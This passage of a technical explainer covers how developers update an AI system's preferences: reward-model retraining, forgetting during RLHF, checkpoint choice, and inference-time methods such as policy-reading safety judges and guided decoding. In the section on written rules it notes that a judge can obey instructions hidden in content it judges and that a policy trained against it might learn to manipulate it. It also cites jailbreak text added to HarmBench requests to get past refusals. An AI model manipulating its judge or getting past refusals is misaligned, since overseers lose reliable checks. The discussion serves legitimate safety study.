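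Freezing the backbone removed that risk but gave mixed results. On a Qwen chat model with 1.8 billion parameters, the reward head chose correctly 53.3% of the time on a reading test, compared with 67.5% for the model's own probabilities. On a suite of language-understanding tasks, the reward head scored 62.4%, compared with 53.9% for the probabilities.

When the reward head and the text generator share one network, a later update is riskier because retraining the backbone for a new preference also changes how the system generates text. The reward head can only select from the candidates it is given, so if all of them are harmful, it will still select a harmful one.

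### When old pairs contradict the new rule

Replay and pooling assume that the old judgements are still right. If a developer has reversed a rule, the old pairs teach the very preference that should go. For otherwise identical pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss has its minimum at a score gap of

$$d^{*} = \ln\frac{n_{for}}{n_{against}}$$

where the two counts are the labels for and against the feature in question.

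Suppose a reward model used to score responses higher for including a reminder about reheating rice and should now score them lower. The developer has 600 old pairs that differ only in the reminder, of which 540 were labelled in favour of it, and 300 new pairs, of which 270 were labelled against it. Suppose also that re-judging the old pairs under the new rule would give 540 labels against the reminder and 60 for it.

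| Treatment of the 600 old pairs | Labels for | Labels against | Best score gap | Chance that the reminder wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old labels | 570 | 330 | +0.55 | 63% |
| Delete the pairs | 30 | 270 | −2.20 | 10% |
| Judge them again | 90 | 810 | −2.20 | 10% |

Keeping the old labels leaves an overall preference for the reminder, even though nine in ten new judgements reject it. Deleting the old pairs leads to the same preference here as judging them again, but judging them again provides three times as many pairs to learn it from.

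Real pairs usually differ in more than one way, so the developer has to sort them before retraining:

1. Write down what the new rule covers. Here it covers reminders in cooking answers but not warnings about medicine doses.
2. Find the old pairs within that scope in which only one answer has a reminder. A language model can do a first search, and people can check a sample of what it finds and what it misses.
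3. If the reminder is the only important difference, have graders judge the pair again, or delete it. Swapping every label automatically would be a mistake, because it would also reverse the 60 old labels that already agree with the new rule.
4. If the answer with the reminder won because the other gave a wrong storage time, keep the label but remove the reminder from the winning answer. The pair then teaches correctness without also rewarding reminders.
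5. Delete pairs whose labels have no clear reason, and keep or add pairs in which a medicine warning should still win.

This procedure follows from the loss function, but none of the studies above tested it. The closest production example is Meta's response to version 12, which used too many emoji. Nie and colleagues changed both the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data, and emoji use became more moderate in the next three versions. Because they made both changes together, the result does not show how much the data contributed.

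Deleting old pairs is enough only if the developer also restarts training. The current reward model has the old preference in its weights, so continuing from it requires new or re-judged pairs that train against that preference. With GRM, uncorrected pairs do additional harm because the text loss also trains the backbone to write the answers that won under the old rule.

Combining reward models can bring the old preference back as well. Suppose three earlier models score the answer with the reminder at 1.5 and the plain answer at 0.3, and the new model reverses these scores. The mean is still higher for the answer with the reminder, 1.2 to 0.6, and the minimum is 0.3 for both. After reversing a rule, the developer should leave the earlier models out of the ensemble or retrain them on corrected pairs.

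## Training the policy on the new reward

An updated reward model doesn't affect an assistant's answers until developers use it to choose among them or to train the policy. Training changes the weights that hold the policy's own knowledge and skills, so it can damage them, as OpenAI documented in 2022.

### What InstructGPT lost

OpenAI made InstructGPT by training the language model GPT-3 to follow instructions, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning against a reward model with six billion parameters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that this training improved helpfulness more than making the model a hundred times larger. The training also lowered the model's scores on several public tests. The table gives results for the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included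 a few worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | After reinforcement learning | With pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC (questions in a conversation) | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
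| RTE (does one sentence follow from a text?) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

The largest losses were in reading and translation. The prompt supplies the text in these tasks, so the losses are evidence of lost skill more than of lost facts. Some of the drop may also reflect a change of style. The reading tests compare the model's wording with a short reference answer, so an assistant that has learned to write full sentences loses marks for the extra words. The model compared with GPT-3 had also been trained on example answers, so reinforcement learning may not have caused the whole loss.

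### Why a larger KL penalty was not enough

OpenAI's training already included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.02. On a smaller model, Ouyang and colleagues raised the coefficient as far as 2.0, a hundred times the default, but the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. Computing the KL penalty relative to GPT-3, instead of the model at the start of reinforcement learning, gave similar results. People rated the answers highest with a coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02.

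The likely reason is that, as noted earlier, the penalty usually covers only the prompts in the training run. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* derives a limit on forgetting that depends on the old prompts instead:

$$\left|\eta_{old}(\tilde{\pi}) - \eta_{old}(\pi)\right| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,D_{old}}$$

The left side is the change in average reward on the old task between the old policy π̃ and the new policy π. B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token between the two policies on the old task.

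Suppose the old task gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and answers have at most 100 tokens. D must be at most 0.0002 to guarantee that accuracy falls by no more than 10 percentage points. This limit covers the worst case, so a policy could drift much further without losing that much accuracy. But the limit applies to divergence on the old prompts, so a small divergence on the new prompts does not guarantee a small loss on the old task.

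A developer who has kept some of the old prompts can add a second penalty computed on them. This requires answers from the old policy, and both networks have to process those answers during training. The penalty protects only the subjects that the kept prompts cover.

### Mixing old data into the training

OpenAI found a better remedy in replay. In addition to the reward and the KL penalty, the objective included a term for predicting ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data:

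$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim pretrain}\left[\log\pi(z)\right]$$

Here z is a piece of pretraining text, and γ, which OpenAI set to 27.8, is the weight of the new term. As the table shows, the largest model regained everything it had lost on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of what it had lost on translation and on DROP.

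OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every answer the policy wrote during reinforcement learning, which doubled the training time. With only four, the model's predictions of pretraining text often got worse as training went on. Early experiments with 32 gave better human ratings, but training took several times as long. Even with the doubled training time, the 175-billion-parameter run used less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3's pretraining.

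Pretraining text can also restore habits that preference training had removed. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. When OpenAI added pretraining text, the share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 75.2% to 68.9% with the standard prompt, and from 58.8% to 31.5% with a prompt that combined example questions and an instruction to be careful. With the instruction alone, the share rose from 38.2% to 49.4%.

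In 2023, Meta found that Llama 2 could lose skills between rounds of preference training. One later version got worse at writing rhyming lines after a round that trained only on answers from the round before. Meta then added the best answers from earlier rounds back into the training data and reported that this solved the problem, but gave no figures. The earlier answers already demonstrated the missing skill, so the fix was simple once someone noticed the loss.

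Replay can also dilute the update. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on 10,000 safety pairs, which raised its score on StrongReject, the test of refusing harmful requests, from 44.83 to 63.60. When they mixed in 10,000 general pairs, the score reached only 46.89. The mixture preserved factual recall well, with SimpleQA scores of 3.33 before training and 3.29 after, but it lost most of the intended safety gain. A developer can compensate by giving the new pairs more weight, but this reduces the protection replay provides. The developer also has to remove or correct old answers that contradict the new rule, as with old preference pairs.

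### Elastic weight consolidation

Some methods protect the old weights directly and so need no old data during the new training. The best known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. It adds a penalty for moving each weight, and the penalty is larger for weights that matter more to the old task:

$$L = L_{new} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{old})^2$$

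F, a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, is the average squared change in the log-probability of an old answer per unit change in weight i. A weight that hardly affects the old answers can change with little penalty, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty.

In the two-weight model from earlier, both weights affect the old answer equally, so each has an F of 1 if we assume the errors have unit variance. The model starts at (1, 1), and the developer wants the input (1, 0) to give 3. With λ at 1 and a squared-error loss of ½(error)², training ends at (2, 1). The new answer is then 2 instead of 3, and the old answer has changed from 2 to 3. With λ at 9, training ends at (1.2, 1). The old answer is then 2.2, close to its original value of 2, but the new answer has only risen from 1 to 1.2.

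This compromise is unnecessary, because weights of (3, −1) give 3 on the new input and 2 on the old one. EWC can't find them because it penalises each weight separately. Raising the first weight doesn't change the old answer if the second falls by the same amount, but EWC discards the off-diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix, which hold this information. With the full matrix, the penalty for moving to (3, −1) would be zero. However, the full matrix for a model with eight billion weights has about 64 billion billion entries, which is too many to store.

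The diagonal version is practical, but it takes extra compute and storage. The developer has to run backpropagation through the old model on a sample of old data to estimate F, then store each protected weight's old value and its diagonal entry in F.

### Training on the policy's own answers

Another approach is to choose a training method that changes the policy less. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate fixed examples. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning that the policy learns from answers it has just written.

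They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings to compare those that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left scores on six older language tests almost unchanged, while imitation lowered them, most severely after training on mathematics.

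To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that could be trained to completion. They trained it to classify images of clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, accepting any digit of the same parity as a correct label, and then trained it further on the digits alone. When they plotted how much it forgot about clothing against the KL divergence from the original model on the digits, both training methods followed the same curve. The curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and a similar curve explained 71% in the language models. A distance between weights that used the Fisher information, as EWC does, explained only 58% in the small network.

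Their explanation is easiest to see with one question. Suppose the policy gives a correct answer A 30% of the time, another correct answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers the other 60%. The nearest policy that is always right keeps A and B in the same proportion, at 75% and 25%. Its divergence from the original policy is

$$D_{KL} = \ln\frac{1}{0.3+0.1} \approx 0.92$$

A policy trained to imitate examples that contain only B has a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a success-or-failure reward converges to the nearest policy.

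They also constructed digit labels that led to this nearest policy. A network trained to imitate those labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. This suggests that forgetting depends on where training ends, and that reinforcement learning usually happens to end close to where it started.

This helps less with a reward update than it seems to. A learned reward model gives graded scores, so without a KL penalty the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, and nothing makes training stop at the nearest acceptable policy. Even the nearest policy can be far away when the update reverses a preference. If the old policy adds the rice reminder 99% of the time, a policy that never adds it has a divergence of at least ln(100), or about 4.6, on those questions. DPO on a fixed set of pairs probably also gives less protection, because SimPO, a related method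 that learns from fixed pairs, caused about as much forgetting as imitation did.

### How well the explanation has held up

Several 2026 papers have tested whether on-policy training itself reduces forgetting. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, point out that comparisons between reinforcement learning and imitation change several things at once. They used distillation, in which a small student model learns to match the word probabilities of a larger teacher. This let them change which model generated the training text and keep the rest of the training the same.

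Who wrote the text made little difference. The best average accuracy on the new tasks was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered much more. Average scores on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower of two rates, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times higher. With one of the two loss functions, the model learned the new task about as well at the lower rate as at the higher one.

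These findings weaken the case for on-policy data but not necessarily the link between drift and forgetting. Training on student text and training on teacher text both move the student towards the same teacher, so the student may end up in about the same place either way. If so, Shenfeld and colleagues would expect similar forgetting from both. Piskorz and colleagues also found that training with on-policy text made students better at harder versions of an arithmetic task, although this advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

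A small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) suggests that drift does not fully explain forgetting. Two models had drifted from their starting point by almost exactly the same amount, but one kept about 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. The experiment measured drift differently from *RL's Razor*, so the results do not conflict directly. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) gives a theoretical reason not to rely on the label "on-policy". In the method it analyses, the policy writes its own answers but learns from a copy of itself that has extra information in its prompt. This generally moves the policy further than the task requires.

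*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) suggests why imitation can do damage even when every example is correct. In its simple linear model, learning the examples' style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers. For the rice update, plain answers by one terse author would teach terseness along with the new rule.

A lower learning rate is the easiest thing for a developer to try before adopting a more complicated method. A high rate may also explain why low-rank adapters preserved the policy's knowledge so poorly in one experiment by Sun and colleagues. After imitation and then DPO with adapters, Qwen answered none of the SimpleQA questions correctly, and its score on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 73.50 to 64.79. The learning rate for the adapters was 100 times the rate for training the whole network. Adapters normally use higher rates,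 though, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the rate or the adapters themselves caused the losses.

### Gradient projection

EWC discourages movement, while gradient projection removes the part of each training step that would disturb the old task. In the two-weight model, the new input pushes the weights along (1, 0), and the old answer changes along (1, 1). Subtracting the part of the push that lies along (1, 1) gives

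$$(1,0) - \frac{(1,0)\cdot(1,1)}{(1,1)\cdot(1,1)}\,(1,1) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The weights therefore move from (1, 1) to (3, −1), which gives 3 on the new input and still gives 2 on the old one. EWC did not find this solution. But projection protects only what the developer chose to protect. After projection, the input (0, 1) gives −1. It originally gave 1, and would still have given 1 after ordinary training, which ends at (3, 1).

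The method that Sun and colleagues used to remove interfering gradients from safety training, called OGPSA, works this way. They took 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones, calculated the gradient of the model's loss on each set, and removed both directions from every safety update:

$$\tilde{g} = g - U(U^{\top}g)$$

Here g is the gradient of the safety loss, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions to protect. Because these directions change as the model learns, the researchers recalculated them every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 steps in imitation training. In an imitation run, OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary training and 4 hours 5 minutes for replay.

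The next table shows three tests of knowledge after imitation training followed by DPO. GPQA contains difficult science questions.

| Model and test | Before safety training | Ordinary training | OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimpleQA | 3.33 | 0.53 | 3.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 73.50 | 72.14 | 70.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 34.18 | 30.98 | 31.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SimpleQA | 1.90 | 0.28 | 3.28 |
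| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 71.07 | 69.00 | 70.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPQA | 22.90 | 26.94 | 27.95 |

SimpleQA scores recovered in both models, but Qwen's MMLU score fell further with OGPSA than without it. The average gain over ten tests of safety and ability looks more favourable, rising from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen and from 19.74% to 32.98% for Llama. These figures average each test's percentage change from its starting score, which gives great weight to tests with very low starting scores. Qwen's improvement on SimpleQA, from 0.53 to 3.03, accounts for about 7.5 points of the 8.8-point rise in its average. For Llama, SimpleQA contributes 15.8 points, more than the whole rise, because results on the other tests were slightly worse overall. Sun and colleagues advise reading the average alongside the individual scores.

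It is also unclear how much of the recovery on SimpleQA is preserved knowledge. Llama finished well above its starting score, which preservation alone cannot explain. When the researchers took their protected directions only from school mathematics problems, Qwen scored 3.44 on SimpleQA after imitation training, almost as high as when the directions came from truthful answers about facts (3.70). It scored 1.16 when they came only from helpful answers. Mathematics problems contain few of the facts tested in SimpleQA, but they do have short, definite answers. The projection may therefore have preserved how readily the model gives such answers, which safety training on refusals would tend to reduce.

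The method is also limited by its first-order approximation, which is accurate only for small steps. As the weights move, the protected directions change and small errors accumulate. When Sun and colleagues calculated the directions once and never updated them, Qwen's SimpleQA score after DPO was 1.50, no better than without projection. Updating them every two steps raised the score to 3.49, but the instruction-following score was 59.89, compared with 63.40 when they were updated every five steps.

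If the model already does the protected task perfectly, the gradient of its loss on that task is zero, so projection has nothing to remove from the update until some damage has occurred. Projection will also tend to block the update if the protected examples include the preference that the developer wants to reverse.

### Selecting the preference pairs

A developer can also reduce the damage by leaving out the pairs that cause most of it. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, propose a method called BALIGN, which gives each pair a risk score before DPO begins. The most important part of the score is the reference margin:

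$$m = \frac{\log\pi_{ref}(y_c|x)}{|y_c|} - \frac{\log\pi_{ref}(y_r|x)}{|y_r|}$$

The margin is the average log-probability per token that the starting model gives to the chosen answer, minus the average it gives to the rejected one. If the margin is large and positive, the model already prefers the chosen answer and has little to learn from the pair. If it is large and negative, the pair contradicts a strong existing tendency, so learning it requires bigger changes. The other two parts of the score are the difference in length between the two answers and the similarity of the pair's vocabulary to that of general ability tests.

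Kim and colleagues divided a preference dataset into fifths by each measure and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each fifth separately. Average general ability fell by 0.08 points after training on the fifth with the lowest margin risk and by 3.48 points after training on the fifth with the highest. When the data was divided by length, the losses were 0.38 and 2.19 points. Vocabulary similarity did not predict forgetting, although the model learned the new preferences less well from pairs with high similarity.

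They then compared the 5% of pairs with the lowest combined risk to a random 5% and to the full dataset. The table gives the results for Llama trained on pairs about harmlessness. Preference accuracy is how often the policy gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

| Training pairs | General ability | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.86 | 45.25 |
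| All | 71.44 | 53.92 |
| Random 5% | 75.78 | 52.25 |
| BALIGN's 5% | 75.93 | 56.07 |

Using less data prevented most of the loss of general ability. Training on a random 5% of the pairs cut the loss from 5.42 points to 1.08, and careful selection cut it only slightly further, to 0.93. Here, selection mainly helped the model learn the preferences better. On Qwen, selection did more to prevent forgetting, reducing the loss from 0.70 points with random pairs to 0.13.

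This method suits an update that extends existing preferences better than one that reverses them. If the old policy strongly favours the rice reminder, every pair that rejects the reminder has a large negative margin, and BALIGN may discard the examples the update depends on. The answers in those pairs also differ in length, since the reminder makes one longer. A developer could exempt the pairs about the new rule and apply the filter to the rest, though Kim and colleagues did not test this.

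### A sequence of preference changes

An assistant in use for several years will go through many updates, and each can weaken the results of earlier ones. Later training unrelated to preferences can do the same. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes models that went through preference training and were then trained on mathematics problems. The further they drifted from their starting point, as measured by KL divergence, the more their safety and helpfulness scores fell, although larger models lost less.

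*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* proposes a relative of EWC for long sequences, called Continual Policy Optimization (CPO). After each task, CPO finds the weights that moved most and adds them to a protected set. During later tasks, it penalises the movement of those weights:

$$L = L_{RL} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k\in S}\left|\theta_k - \tilde{\theta}_k\right|$$

S is the protected set, n is the number of weights in it, and θ̃ is the model's weights after the previous task. CPO needs neither old data nor the extra gradient calculations of EWC. It assumes that weights that moved a lot while the model learned a task are important for that task. The derivation supports this only if other influences on movement, such as noise in the gradients, do not vary too much among the important weights.

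In tests on five tasks, ranging from medical questions to financial charts, models trained with CPO forgot less than those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning at three model sizes. These tasks have checkable answers and do not contradict one another. Preferences sometimes contradict one another, and CPO could then hinder training, because the weights that changed most when the policy learned to add the rice reminder are probably among those that must change again when the rule changes.

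COPR and LifeAlign were designed for preferences. For each set of preferences, COPR uses the formula for the ideal policy to estimate how probable each sampled answer should be. It then trains the policy to match those probabilities, with a penalty that keeps the policy near the ideal it had reached for earlier sets. LifeAlign combines a modified preference loss with a memory step, which compresses what each update has changed and merges it into a long-term store. Both methods aim to keep earlier preferences, so a developer who reverses a rule would first have to remove the old version from what the method has stored.

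### Which checkpoint to start from

The developer also has to decide whether to continue from the latest policy or return to the checkpoint from before preference training. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, restarting from the original policy was the most robust choice. The formula for the ideal policy suggests one reason. Suppose a policy has already reached its optimum under an old reward, and the developer uses it as the reference model for training on a new reward. The ideal result is then

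$$\pi_{new}(y|x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r_{old}(x,y) + r_{new}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

When the old policy serves as the reference model, the old reward is still added to the new one. In the rice example, the old reward favours the reminder by 1.2 points. If the new reward opposes it by 1.2 points, the two cancel, and the policy adds the reminder half the time. Lowering β makes no difference, because it increases the effect of both rewards equally. If the developer instead uses the original reference model, which added the reminder half the time, the new policy adds it only 23% of the time with β at 1, and almost never with β at 0.1.

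In theory, only the choice of reference model matters here, not the starting weights. In practice, training stops before it reaches the optimum, so a policy that starts with a strong tendency will probably keep some of it. Starting again also prevents drift from accumulating over many updates.

The best default is therefore to start from the checkpoint saved just before preference training and to use it as the reference too. This works only if the new reward model covers every preference developers want to keep, because the restarted policy has to learn them all again. If the reward model learned only from new cooking pairs, a restart would lose what the old policy had learned about medicine warnings, and continuing from the latest policy would be safer.

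Continuing from the latest weights also makes sense when the policy has gained skills since the earlier checkpoint that would take a lot of training to teach again. If the new reward reverses a rule, the developer could keep the latest weights but measure the KL penalty from the older model, though this would also pull the policy away from its newer skills on the training prompts.

How the starting checkpoint is trained seems to matter less. Ouyang and colleagues tried one or two passes through the example answers, and pretraining text making up 0%, 10% or 50% of the data. Human ratings after reinforcement learning were best with 10% pretraining text, but did not depend strongly on these choices.

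## Changing values without retraining the main model

A developer can avoid damaging the main model's knowledge by leaving its weights alone and changing the system around it. The new values can go into a written rule that a judge model reads, a calculation that adjusts the probabilities of possible next words, a second model that rewrites finished answers, or a small module that guides the main model as it writes. Switching the addition off restores the original system exactly. While it is on, though, users see the combined output, which can be worse than what the main model would have written alone.

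### Rules written as text

An ordinary reward model or safety classifier infers a rule from thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open models that instead read a written policy and a piece of content, reason about them in words, and return a label. OpenAI first developed the approach for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for matching experts' judgements. After that training, OpenAI can update its safety policies by editing their text, which it reports takes less time than retraining a classifier.

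The gpt-oss-safeguard models moderate content, and their labels are cruder than a reward model's scores. A developer could still use the labels to choose between candidate answers or to send an answer back for another attempt. Training the policy with the labels as a reward would bring back all the risks of policy training.

Vague text is the most obvious way for this design to fail. If the new rule is that cooking answers "should generally avoid unnecessary reminders", the judge has to decide what is unnecessary, and it will fall back on the values from its own training. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the online-safety organisation ROOST, advises against words such as "generally" and "usually". It recommends definitions, criteria and four to six short examples close to the boundary, along with a statement of which rule wins in a conflict. A better rule for the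 rice reminder might read:

> An answer about food breaks this rule if it gives reheating advice the user did not ask for. Warnings about medicines never break it. If an answer would be unsafe without the advice, the food-safety rule takes precedence.

Even this version leaves the judge to work out when an answer would be unsafe, which depends on what the judge knows about food.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the two models with Safety Reasoner, GPT-5 and the gpt-oss models they came from. In the first test, a model had to label each item correctly under several policies at once. The other two columns give F1 scores, which fall if a model misses violations or flags harmless content.

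| Model | Correct under every policy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column understate accuracy on individual policies, because one wrong label makes the whole item count as wrong. A model with 86% accuracy on each of five policies, and independent errors, would score 47%. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so we can't work out the accuracy on individual policies.

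None of these tests clearly measures accuracy on rules that were absent from the models' training. The 2022 set used OpenAI's internal policies, and the ToxicChat prompt was a short adaptation of some of them. A stricter test would have the judge label the same answers under two opposite rules, one requiring the rice reminder and one forbidding it. A judge that follows the written rule should reverse its labels. If its labels stay the same, it is applying its own preference, and editing the rule will not change much.

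Rules can also interfere with one another, even though no weights change. OpenAI found that adding more policies to a prompt that already contains several causes "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy". Early testing suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, though the models could still give reasonable results at about 10,000. A developer who adds a cooking rule should therefore retest the judge on the medicine rules, just as they would after retraining a reward model.

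Building the judge does change weights, but only once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model answered 14.2% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly, compared with 16.8% for the model it came from. The smaller one improved slightly, from 6.7% to 7.2%. Later edits to the policy text don't change the weights, so they cannot add to the larger model's loss.

The larger drawback is the compute needed at run time, because the judge has to reason about each item. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of OpenAI's total compute. To reduce this, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content needs the slower review, and sometimes runs that review while the user is reading the answer. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy. Written rules are therefore most useful when the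 rules change often or examples are scarce.

The judge's written reasoning makes mistakes easier to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the judge followed the rule. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy. The judge may also follow instructions hidden in the content it is judging. In a chat test where a user's message tried to override the system's instructions, the smaller model resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the original gpt-oss model. This test was outside the models' intended use, but a judge also receives its policy in the system message and the untrusted content in the user message. A model trained against such a judge might learn to write answers that manipulate it into giving a good label.

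Researchers have also built reward models that take written principles, such as the one in *RewardAnything* (2025). *RewardAnything* leaves open how much small changes in wording affect the model's scores and whether someone could manipulate the principles. It also notes that it is hard to predict all the ways a principle will affect the behaviour of a model trained on it. A developer who changes one sentence about reminders may find that the policy has become curt.

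*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) suggests that the choice of principles matters. GPT-4o wrote principles for each test item and scored the answers under them, and the researchers kept the principles that had led to correct scores. Principles that the tested models wrote for themselves barely improved their judgements. With the filtered principles, one model improved from 75.9 to 77.8 on one benchmark and from 55.6 to 57.5 on another, and a second model improved from 64.0 to 68.0 and from 55.8 to 57.3 on the same benchmarks. These gains probably overstate the benefit, because the filter used the correct answers. A developer writing a new rule can't filter principles this way until people have judged some examples under that rule.

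### Reweighting the next word

Guided decoding applies the formula for the ideal policy while the main model is writing, instead of training the model towards it. At each step, the main model gives every possible next token t a probability p. A separate scorer gives it a score s, and the system computes

$$p_{new}(t) = \frac{p(t)\,\exp(s(t)/\beta)}{\sum_u p(u)\,\exp(s(u)/\beta)}$$

Suppose two options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and scores of 0 and 1. With β at 1, the second option's probability is multiplied by 2.72 before rescaling, and the new probabilities are about 0.36 and 0.64. If the second option had started at 0.001, it would reach only about 0.003. The scorer can raise the probability of options the main model already proposes, but it has little effect on options the main model almost never writes.

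Lowering β strengthens the guidance. At 0.1, the option that started at 0.001 reaches about 0.96. It also magnifies the scorer's mistakes. Suppose the main model adds the rice reminder 99% of the time, and the new score favours the plain answer by 1.2 points. Cutting the reminder to about one answer in ten requires a β of roughly 0.18. At that setting, wrongly adding half a point to an option elsewhere multiplies its odds by about 16. The more strongly the frozen model favours its old behaviour, the lower the developer has to set β, and the more damage a flawed scorer can do.

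Scoring unfinished answers is another difficulty, because reward models normally learn from complete ones. In theory, the right multiplier for a token is the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the main model might finish the answer after it, where r is the finished answer's reward. Suppose the plain answer earns 1, the answer with a reminder earns 0, and β is 1. If one opening word leads to the plain answer 80% of the time and another does so 10% of the time, their multipliers are

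$$0.8e + 0.2 \approx 2.37, \qquad 0.1e + 0.9 \approx 1.17$$

If the two words were equally likely before, the first now has a probability of 67%. The scorer has to predict how the main model will continue, which is what a value function does in reinforcement learning. If the developer replaces the main model, the continuations will change and the scorer may need retraining.

Choosing among complete answers, as Direct Preference Heads do, avoids scoring fragments but depends just as much on what the main model generates. If the main model generates the plain answer 1% of the time, only about 15% of 16-sample sets will include it.

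In *Toward Stable Value Alignment*, Chen and colleagues compared several ways of guiding a frozen Llama-3.2-3B model. They used HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, with text added to each request to get past the model's refusals. Without guidance, 67.0% of the attacks succeeded. Two guided-decoding systems from 2021, GeDi and DExperts, cut this to 32.0% and 29.0%. DExperts uses two extra language models, one trained on desirable text and one on undesirable text, and raises a token's probability if the first model finds it more likely than the second does:

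$$p_{new}(t) \propto p(t)\left(\frac{p_{good}(t)}{p_{bad}(t)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With α at 1, if the good model gives a word a probability of 0.2 and the bad model gives it 0.05, the word's probability rises fourfold before rescaling. The log of this ratio acts as the score, much as DPO uses a ratio of probabilities to represent a reward. To update the rule, a developer retrains one or both of the extra models on new examples and leaves the main model unchanged. Both extra models have to run for every token, which adds computation to each answer.

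Chen and colleagues ran this comparison to test their own method, so they may have put less effort into tuning the older systems. They also did not report how GeDi or DExperts affected ordinary tasks.

### Rewriting finished answers

VISA, by a different Chen and colleagues, keeps the main model frozen and uses a smaller model to change the values expressed in its answers. It represents those values as ten numbers between −1 and 1, one for each basic human value in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, achievement and benevolence.

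VISA has three trained parts. A detector estimates the original answer's values. A translator turns an instruction, such as "make this more cautious", into a change in those values, and the system adds the change to the detector's estimate to get a target:

$$v_{target} = \mathrm{clip}(v_{orig} + \Delta v,\, -1,\, 1)$$

If an answer has a security value of 0.5 and the translator specifies an increase of 1, the sum is 1.5, which is clipped to the scale's maximum of 1. A rewriter then uses the question, the original answer and this target value to produce the version the user sees.

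To train the rewriter, Chen and colleagues had it write eight versions of each answer and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The reward is

$$R = \left(\frac{v_{pred}\cdot v_{target}}{\|v_{pred}\|\,\|v_{target}\|} + 1\right) + M(y_{orig}, y_{new})$$

The part in brackets is the value reward, which ranges from 0 to 2 and measures how closely the detector's reading of the new answer aligns in direction with the target. M is the consistency reward, which comes from a language model that judges whether the original and new answers each follow from the other.

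The value reward does not depend on how strongly a rewrite expresses the values overall. If the target is 1 for security and 0.5 for benevolence, a rewrite that scores 0.5 and 0.25 gets the full reward, though it expresses both values only half as strongly. Chen and colleagues chose this measure because it captures the relative profile of the values and is less affected by differences in scale.

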